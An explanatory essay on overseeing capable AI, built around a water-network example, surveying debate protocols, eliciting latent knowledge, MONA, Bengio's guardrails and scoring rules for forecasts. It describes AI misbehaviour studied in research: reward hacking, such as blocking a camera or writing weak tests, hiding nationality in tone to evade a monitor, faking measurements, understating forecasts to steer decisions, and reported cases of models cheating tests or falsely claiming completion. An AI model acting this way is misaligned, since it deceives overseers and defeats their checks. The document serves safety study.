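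The fourth row works by repeated halving. Alice states how much water the simulated reservoir holds after 30 years. She also states how much it holds after 15 years, along with whatever else the simulation tracks. If her final figure is wrong, either her 15-year figures are wrong or the second half doesn't follow from them. Bob says which half contains the error, Alice gives the figures for the middle of that half, and so on. Thirty years contain about 15.8 million minutes, so after 24 rounds they disagree about a single minute, which the judge can calculate by hand.

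The judge learns that Alice ran the simulation correctly, but not whether the simulation resembles the town. The method also requires a simulation without chance events such as random weather.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how few bits (single yes-or-no values) of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of a million logic gates could answer the question, the judge needs to read fewer than 23 bits. For all problems that debate can efficiently decide, the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the debaters played perfectly and the judge made no mistakes, human attention would hardly limit the size of the decision.

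Human judges make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues list several ways those mistakes could spoil a debate. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so Bob may fail to convince the judge that a statement is false if the judge believed it from the start. A sound argument may also depend on concepts the judge doesn't have. The judge can sometimes still follow the logic. If Alice and Bob agree that every pipe of a certain type is safe and that the new main is of that type, the judge can see that Alice contradicts herself when she denies that the main is safe. But much expert reasoning can't be reduced to steps like that.

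The judge can also reward a debater for saying that a question is too hard to settle and successfully defending that position. For the network redesign, an honest "nobody can tell" would be far better than a false assurance. If debaters could win too easily this way, though, debates would settle nothing. Experiments with language models have since given some support to debate, mostly with AI judges.

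### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the PSPACE theorem, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can always find Alice's false step. Real AI systems have limits, and in 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can exploit them by splitting an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose in experiments, though no one had set out to produce it, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the result as long, complicated chains of argument with no short rebuttal.

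Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, then splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One half must contain one, but Bob has no practical way to find out which. If he guesses, he has to pick the right half about 1,000 times in a row to narrow the range to a single number that the judge can check.

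In this case Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test. There is rarely such a test for claims about a water network. The judge also can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate (2023), drops the step-by-step splitting. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that an honest debater can then win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. An AI that had written a program, for example, would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer each plausible criticism in advance.

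In their own protocol, Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to state how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can give each half a 50% chance of being free of divisors. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she can't show that he is wrong, and she loses.

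Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn its conclusion. If every available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by defining stability differently.

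### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part at random for further debate, so he doesn't need to know which part is false.

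Suppose both sides agree that a statistical method is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them meet that standard. If the method isn't justified, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the ones she counts as support, so Bob can check one of those at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol lets him reject that argument.

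Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with *ρ*, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debaters have to break claims down *d* times before a person can judge one, a single run has at least a 1 in *ρ*ᵈ chance of catching a false claim. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1 in 64, so 191 runs would give at least a 95% chance of catching it. Each run needs one human judgement, whereas the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at the bottom level if every claim had 99 parts.

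The saving disappears when every part of a claim has to be true. Suppose the new network has 5,000 joints and one bad joint would poison the water. The claim that the network is safe has a *ρ* of 5,000, and an inspector would need to check 4,750 joints to have a 95% chance of finding one bad joint. If the network could tolerate up to 249 bad joints, *ρ* would be 20, and about 59 random checks would give the same chance of finding a bad joint in a dangerous network. Engineers can therefore make a large decision easier to oversee by adding redundancy, as long as the joints don't all share a defect that the inspectors also miss.

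Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that only asks people for verdicts, however clever, needs a number of human judgements that grows in proportion to *ρ* to the power *d*. Using fewer judgements would require some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe human judgement precisely enough for the known mathematical techniques to apply.

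Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to using two debaters because debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which they think may be unrealistic. They show how a single untrusted AI can prove its result to a checker who consults people only a few times. One of their methods requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, which is a special case of the condition Li and colleagues use. To meet this requirement, they suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would remove individual mistakes, but not a misconception that all the people share.

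These theorems describe what happens when the AI systems play well, but developers also need a way to train them to do so. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that the theory should centre on learning. Irving and colleagues had already described one way training might go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest, and with no lies to spot, they forget how to spot them. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

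### Whether people can check the largest plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, thinks people can't safely check any AI output powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. He argues that the AI would choose a plan that powerful because of consequences people hadn't foreseen and wouldn't foresee by reading it.

He discussed a possible exception with the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. A computer can check a mathematical proof by fixed rules, so a badly motivated author can't get a false step accepted by being persuasive. When people judge a scientific theory, however, an AI could win their approval with one that is convincing but wrong. Proofs also have limits, because nobody knows which theorem would be enough to make the world safe. Even for the waterworks, a proof could show that a design meets its written specification,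 but not that the specification covers everything the town needs.

Christiano describes an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the design with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it. If they reject every plan they don't understand, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

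In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour, Christiano described how he hoped to escape this choice. Developers would train a planning AI by having supervisor AIs evaluate a random sample of its decisions. The supervision would have to be good enough that an action would be expected to score badly if the planner knew people would reject it on reflection. Supervisors could keep up with the planner because they would learn from the same data. In the reservoir example, the supervisor would also have read the borehole record.

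Alfour objected that developers can't rehearse the largest plans in training. A supervisor could learn from thousands of pipe repairs whose results are known, but no town rebuilds its whole network often enough to provide that many examples. Developers could simulate rebuilds, but the supervisor would learn only about the dangers that someone had included in the simulation.

Christiano's reply is strongest where supervisors might fail because they know less than the planner. Alfour's objection applies even when both have learned everything there is to learn. The planner also lacks practice, since it has never seen a plan of that size succeed. But it can find a plan that looks good to its supervisor without being able to find one that is good. How serious this is depends on how well a supervisor's skill carries over from the plans it has practised on to much larger ones, and neither man's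 argument settles that.

Many people with different views of the outcome agree that humans will need help to supervise AI. Jaan Tallinn and Ngo, in a chapter on supervising AI delegates, suggest automating part of the supervision. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between AI and its human supervisors widens, especially when the AI works very fast and in great volume. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI in the oversight itself. They also assume that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so that developers can test each method on a slightly weaker system first.

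### Judging a whole programme of research

Some decisions rest on hundreds of results. AI developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe to release. People would then have to judge each result and what the results together imply. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automating this research could lead developers to confidently release a dangerous system, even if none of the agents was trying to deceive them.

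They start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in consistent ways. One is deciding what an experiment shows about danger in the real world. Developers can't test a powerful AI by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

Reviewers can also go wrong when they combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new AI is safe as if it secretly has aims of its own, and that the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If the papers are independent, the chance that the AI has secret aims falls to about 0.1%. If all ten results depend entirely on the same assumption, they count as one paper, and the chance is 33%. A reviewer who checked every paper and found no mistakes could still be wrong by a factor of more than 300 by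 misjudging whether the papers are independent.

Debate is of limited help in safety assessments. Li and colleagues' protocol requires both sides to agree at the start on a rule for combining the parts of an argument, and people must be able to verify that rule easily. In a safety assessment, finding the rule is much of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain, correlated judgements. Splitting the problem can still help if each part is easier for people to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

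Research by people also contains hidden errors. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led the field to abandon the idea. Researchers can correct such mistakes because later results expose them. If they make a mistake about a dangerous AI, however, they might discover it only when the AI causes a catastrophe.

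Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the kind reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current systems' errors are often more obvious. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was given impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

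These arguments conflict with Leike's claim that research is easier to check than to produce, though each could be true of different kinds of research. A reviewer can rerun an experiment or check a proof with less effort than it took to devise. But deciding whether 200 experiments justify releasing a new system may be no easier for the reviewer than for the AI that ran them.

As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. Developers would score the studies by how well a separate AI could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have fewer correlated results to combine, but a study could score well by reproducing original conclusions that were wrong.

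## What a predicted outcome shows and what it leaves out

The people of a town can't check every pipe in a new water network, but they know they want clean water, steady pressure and an affordable bill. An AI could predict the outcome of each plan, and people could choose the outcome they liked best instead of judging the plans themselves. They could then use a plan that none of them understood, provided the prediction covered everything they care about.

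### The diamond that only looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this proposal with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The vault contains so much machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate it, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.

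A person watches the predicted footage and judges whether it looks good. Developers train a model to imitate those judgements, so the AI can score far more futures than anyone could watch. The AI then searches possible action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well. If a thief is climbing in through the roof, that sequence might involve dozens of locks, gates and alarms. The owner doesn't need to understand the sequence, because the footage shows the thief outside and the diamond on its pedestal.

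Another sequence of actions might let the thief take the diamond and leave a perfect fake. The predicted footage would accurately show something that looks like the diamond, so the owner would approve. The search only compares scores, so it will pick this sequence if that is the easiest way to get good footage, even if the AI doesn't intend any deception.

At the waterworks, the predicted view might be the control room's pressure display. A plan could keep every gauge at three bar by sending water past the gauges first, while the streets between them got no water.

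More cameras or gauges would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent ones is sensible. But a powerful enough search might find a plan that fools them all. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI, which is supposed to be guarding it.

The predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations if it relies on the theft to predict the footage. Information that a system's internal model contains but its outputs don't report is called latent knowledge. If the owner could ask whether the real diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without working out how the trick works.

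### Reporting the facts or reporting what a person would believe

To get such answers, developers could give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. The reporter would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in plain language. Developers would train it on scenes people can label with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes people can't understand.

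Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports that it is in the thief's bag. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage, and reports that belief.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
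|---|---|---|---|
| The gate stops the thief | Diamond present | Diamond present | Diamond present |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| A weak AI covers the lens with a crude photograph while the thief works | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| A strong AI arranges a perfect fake | Diamond gone | Diamond present | Diamond present, which is wrong |

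The two reporters give the same answers in the first three scenes, so even a million more examples like those wouldn't distinguish them. They give different answers in the fourth, but people would label it incorrectly, and training on that label would favour the human simulator because it copies people's mistakes. Any other mistake in the labels would favour it for the same reason.

Christiano and colleagues think that translating the predictor's own understanding may well be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and they don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. By their deliberately strict standard, a training method fails if they can describe a plausible case in which it goes wrong. Their argument therefore shows that good results on labelled scenes can't establish that a reporter is honest, but it doesn't show how often a reporter would be dishonest.

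### Experiments on reading out latent knowledge

Researchers have looked for latent knowledge in language models using questions with known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth does. Across six models and ten sets of questions, answers based on this pattern were about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

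Like truth, a person's opinion fits this pattern, because someone who believes a statement usually rejects its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can pass the same consistency test. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find the most prominent feature, which could be the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. A reporter built on that feature would be much like the human simulator.

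Labels on easy questions gave better results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. On a standard measure of how well true and false statements can be told apart, the best detector recovered 89% of what the wrong answers had lost, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from.

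Roger and colleagues (2023) came closer to the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four sets of texts in which several measurements all indicated success, and the task was to tell real successes from faked ones. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the sets but left clear room for improvement.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Writing the first words of a model's answer often got it to reveal the fact, though in one setting methods that read the model's internal activity worked better.

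These results are encouraging for facts that people can state and check. In each experiment, however, the researchers knew the truth and could see whether a method had found it. An overseer judging a network that no human could have designed would have no known answers to check the method against.

### Harm that nobody asked about

Even an honest reporter answers only the questions people ask. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) that people overseeing something smarter than themselves won't know what to ask. If they never ask about a side effect, the AI has no reason to deceive them about it and may never think about it. People have similarly destroyed many species by draining marshes or spraying crops for reasons that had nothing to do with the animals.

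Suppose the town asks how a new reservoir would affect pressure, water quality and bills, and the AI answers all three questions truthfully. The reservoir would also lower the water table in the next valley and dry up the farms' wells. The AI hasn't calculated this, because the wells make no difference to the town's supply. Even an overseer who read every step of its reasoning would find no mention of the wells.

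In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Buck Shlegeris suggests asking the AI a broader question, such as whether people will be happy with the outcome of the proposed action. He thinks a dangerous AI could often answer this easily, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. He and Rohin Shah also doubt that an AI could take power by accident while people were watching for it. Shah points out that the AI would have to reject easy plans that would expose it, which suggests it was considering what people would notice.

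Wentworth replies that nobody knows how to train an AI to turn such a question into a query to its own model of the world. The AI might produce a plausible answer unrelated to what it represents internally, and people would deceive themselves by believing it. The question can also miss harm that people wouldn't notice but would object to if they knew. For example, people in town might be happy with the reservoir if none of them ever heard about the farms.

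Another participant, leogao, distinguishes an AI that has worked out that the wells will dry up but doesn't care from one that hasn't worked this out. A method for eliciting latent knowledge would reveal the problem only in the first case. Donald Hobson expects a superhuman AI to keep track of every consequence that might matter to it. Wentworth replies "Lazy data structures", referring to programs that calculate a value only when they need it.

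William_S, also in the discussion, proposes training an AI critic that would earn a reward of 1 if its criticism made people unhappy with the outcome of an action, and 0 otherwise. This addresses Wentworth's objection more directly than a broad question does, because the critic would be rewarded for finding the dry wells even though nobody had mentioned them. But it would also be rewarded for making good plans sound harmful. William_S therefore thinks overseers would need something like debate to test the critic's claims, which brings back the difficulties of judging a debate.

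### Rewarding steps that the overseer expects to help

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding it, and it can teach the AI to habitually produce misleading outcomes. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the AI's designers wouldn't want. If the reward depends on results, training can teach the AI to prepare a trick many steps in advance.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which uses the overseer's foresight in place of observed results. In ordinary training, a step earns credit for its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

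Suppose the waterworks AI moves a gauge to a place where the pressure is always high. Ordinary training would reward the AI for next month's excellent readings. Under MONA, its reward would depend only on how the overseer rated the move. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as they see no good reason for the move.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three simplified settings:

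- In a small grid world, the AI had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so an AI that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect two rewards. AIs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.
- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests so simple that poor programs could pass them. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the researchers had kept back.
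- In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had invented data in which nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never caught this. The MONA model did not use nationality.

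In the grid world, the AI could still do well without cheating when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval scores, if they chose a suitable planning distance. But the scores had to come from expectations. In the loan task, the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model went on to make.

A more accurate forecast can also make approval less safe. An overseer might ask a prediction market how well each loan summary will score. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. As in the SmartVault example, an accurate forecast would measure the wrong thing.

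MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and the AI can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. MONA also keeps the AI from learning strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go-playing AI AlphaGo. Experts first thought it was a blunder, and an AI trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. MONA would likewise tend to limit the town to network designs whose steps made sense to its engineers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm.

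In practice, an overseer would probably have to train a model to give the approvals. Heath (*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, 2026) tried this in the grid world. In the data from the original experiments, the AI cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, it also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

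Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The AI didn't cheat, but this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an AI that can barely do the task may not have had time to discover how to cheat.

### Blocking actions that a predictor considers dangerous

A forecast can also determine whether a planning AI is allowed to act. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a separate predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

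Several theories may fit the available data but give different estimates of the danger. Suppose the waterworks AI plans to close a valve quickly, and the predictor considers three theories about the condition of the water main.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of a burst if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The main is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| The main is worn | 25% | 1% |
| The main is cracked | 5% | 40% |

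The average chance of a burst is about 2.3%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, which here is 40%. The guardrail would then block the action until someone had inspected the main.

In Bengio and colleagues' more general version, a theory is plausible if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. The cracked main qualifies when *α* is 0.03, but when *α* is 0.1 it doesn't, and the estimate falls to 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is small enough, and the predictor gave the true theory some probability from the start, the highest estimate from any plausible theory will very probably never be lower than the true risk.

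This guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the town wanted 95% confidence, *α* would have to be below 1 in 20,000. Some far-fetched theories could then block harmless actions.

The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling game in which an AI chose among ten options for up to 25 turns. A payout above a certain limit made the game explode. With a very small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the AI earned little. With a large *α*, it rejected few actions, and explosions were common. Even a guardrail that used the true risks did badly with a threshold of 10%, because the risks of separate actions add up over 25 turns. The threshold for each action therefore has to be stricter when the AI takes more actions.

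The same caution could help guard against tampering. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when somebody records it make the same predictions as long as the records are correct. Past data therefore can't distinguish them, just as labelled scenes can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories and act on whichever predicts more harm. It could then block the first attempt to falsify the records, if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. Once tampering succeeds, the false records will count as evidence for the wrong theory.

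Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to calculate these probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop the planning AI from finding loopholes in the risk estimates. The predictor might also have its own goals and deliberately underestimate a danger.

To avoid this, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI. Developers would train it to explain data and estimate probabilities, not to pursue goals in the world. It could also make its forecasts for an imagined world where it has no influence, so it would have no way to make them come true.

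*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the point of such a guardrail, noting that by the proposal's own account it must be as intelligent as the AI it checks. If people had a trustworthy AI of that ability, they might have no reason to use the untrusted one. A later version of the design is a partial concession to this argument, since ordinary code that people can inspect would do any planning the system needs and query the predictor as it ran.

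*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes that version, which is also meant to avoid producing a human simulator. It treats most of the training text as a record of what somebody said. "The surveyor wrote that the main is sound" can be true even if the main is cracked, so the predictor has to estimate the probability of "the main is sound" separately, from all the evidence. An overseer who asks whether the main is sound should get that estimate instead of a guess at what the surveyor would say.

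Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data better than separate accounts of why each person said what they did, and they say this premise needs testing. They acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, because a predictor may contain information that it can't express in words. They describe what the sorting of text must achieve but don't give a complete method for doing it.

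Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. They expect the factor to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its forecasts. They haven't measured either quantity in a working system.

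The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For an unprecedented network design, those mistakes could be the greater danger.

### What a useful prediction must contain

For the network redesign, a forecast might compare the two options as follows. The figures are illustrative, and the ranges show how much the predictions of plausible theories differ.

| Over the next ten years | Keep the old network | Build the new one |
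|---|---|---|
| Homes without water for more than a day | 900 (500 to 1,600) | 200 (50 to 2,000) |
| Of those, homes where the gauges read normal | 20 | 90 |
| Average yearly water bill | $400 | $460 |
| Chance that the neighbouring farms' wells run dry | 1% | 3% |

The first row describes the water in people's homes, which is what they care about, rather than readings in the control room. The second row shows where those readings would not match the water in homes. The new network would leave far fewer homes without water, but the operators would miss nearly half of those failures, so the town might ask for more gauges before agreeing to it.

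The ranges matter because the new network is better on average but worse in its worst plausible case, and a forecast that gave only the average would leave that out. The town would want to know which theory produces the figure of 2,000. If the figure depends on unstable ground under one new main, engineers could test the soil before building.

The farms appear in the table only because someone, or a critic, thought of them. The forecast should therefore list the kinds of side effect the AI looked for, so people can spot what is missing. A blank entry for the river downstream would be more useful than no entry, which could mean either that the AI found no harm or that it never looked.

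Without the first column, 200 dry homes might look like a reason to reject the plan. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design makes a similar comparison and blocks an action if it raises the odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system did nothing. Going from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds, while going from 50% to 52% raises them by only about 8%, although both changes add two harmful outcomes per hundred cases. People therefore need to see both probabilities as well as the ratio. They also need to check the forecast for the old network as carefully as the one for the new network, because an AI could make almost any plan look good by exaggerating the harm expected without it.

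## Whether an AI can be given reason to predict honestly

The town can build only one water network, so nobody can check the AI's forecast of how the rejected one would have performed. A forecast for one of several options, most of which nobody will try, is called a conditional prediction. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to reward experts for making such predictions honestly. Their results also apply to an AI, provided it tries to maximize its reward.

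### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

Suppose the AI forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow. It reports a probability *r*, and *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The AI's score is 1 − (*r* − *y*)². A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.99 if it rains and 0.19 if it doesn't.

If the true chance of rain is *p*, the average score is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The AI can't change the weather by forecasting it, so it controls only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. With a 60% chance of rain, an honest forecast earns 0.76 on average and a forecast of 90% earns 0.67. A formula is a proper scoring rule if no forecast earns more on average than an honest one, and it is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. Paying the forecaster $5 whatever happens is proper but not strictly proper, because a dishonest forecast would earn the same $5.

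The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable the event is, so an honest forecaster averages 0.75 on a coin toss and 0.91 on an event with a 10% chance. This difference does no harm as long as the forecaster can't influence which event happens. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, most work on scoring rules assumes that it can't, and McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956.

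### When the forecast decides what happens

Now suppose the town can repair a leaking main in two ways. Option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. Only the AI knows these probabilities. The town asks it for a forecast for each option, chooses the option with the better forecast, and scores the AI only on its forecast for that option.

| What the AI does | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Town chooses | AI's average score |
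|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports both honestly | 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.76 |
| Understates A | 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.91 |
| Overstates B | 0.6 | 0.65 | B | 0.61 |

The AI earns the most by understating how likely A is to work. The town then chooses B, a repair that will probably fail, and the false forecast is never tested because A is never carried out. Overstating B's chances would also lead the town to choose B, but the town would score that forecast and the AI would earn less.

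The AI's record wouldn't reveal the deception. Over many such choices, the options it gave a 10% chance would succeed about 10% of the time, so it would look like an excellent forecaster.

Lying earns more here because the worse option's outcome is easier to predict. If B had a 50% chance of success, getting it chosen would earn 0.75, slightly less than honesty would. If A had a 95% chance, honesty would earn about 0.95. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest when a promising but uncertain plan competes with one that will almost certainly fail.

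### What the town can learn if it always takes the best-looking option

Othman and Sandholm (2010) analysed this problem, assuming that the decision maker always takes the option with the most attractive forecast. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) summarises their result: no scoring rule for a single expert can guarantee the best choice if the rule treats all outcomes alike. Chen and Kash (2011) report in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that no rule can make honesty about every option strictly best when the forecasts fully determine the choice.

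The town can do better by scoring success and failure differently. For options that either succeed or fail, Othman and Sandholm found a rule equivalent to taking one point off the quadratic score whenever the chosen option fails. If the chosen option has a chance *p* of success, an honest forecast then earns *p*² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The AI does best by getting A chosen and reporting its chance of success as 0.6.

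The AI still has no reason to be honest about B, because any figure below 0.6 leads to the same choice and the same score. Chen and Kash call such a rule quasi-strictly proper. The town learns which repair is best and how likely it is to work, but not how much better it is than the alternative. This is a serious gap for the network redesign, because the town also needs a reliable forecast for the old network.

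With more than two possible outcomes, the town learns even less. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and predicts what will happen if the decision maker takes it. They prove that a scoring rule that never discourages the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how valuable its outcome will be on average.

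Suppose one network would certainly be worth $3 million, and another had equal chances of being worth nothing and $6 million. The scoring rule would have to give the AI the same average reward for either. If the town gave an extra reward for an accurate account of the risks, the AI would gain by recommending whichever network was easier to predict. The town therefore can't use such a rule to strictly reward accurate forecasts of details like how many homes might lose water or whether the neighbouring farms' wells would run dry.

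These results assume an expert who maximises its average score, knows how the town will decide, and cares about the decision only because it affects that score. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who also have a stake in the decision, and designs payments that compensate them for decisions they dislike. To set those payments, the decision maker has to know how much the expert stands to gain or lose, which nobody would know about an AI with hidden goals.

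### Sometimes choosing at random

The town could make every forecast count by giving every option some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a method in which the decision maker scores the forecast for the chosen option and divides the score by the probability of choosing that option.

Suppose the town takes the better-looking repair 99% of the time and the other one 1%. If the AI understates A, the town will test that forecast once in a hundred times, but will multiply its score by 100 when it does. The two effects cancel, so the AI's average score is the same as if the town had tested both forecasts. Honest forecasts score 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average. Understating A as 0.05 lowers the total to about 1.37, whichever repair the town is likely to take.

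Choosing at random does very little harm for valve movements. A waterworks that makes 300 movements a day could decide three of them at random, leaving out any that might burst a main, though it would then lose the strict guarantee of honesty about the movements it left out. For the network, the town would have to accept a 1% chance of deliberately building the design it believed to be worse. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that forecasters needn't know the exact probabilities but must trust that the decision maker really could choose any option, so the town couldn't just pretend to accept that chance.

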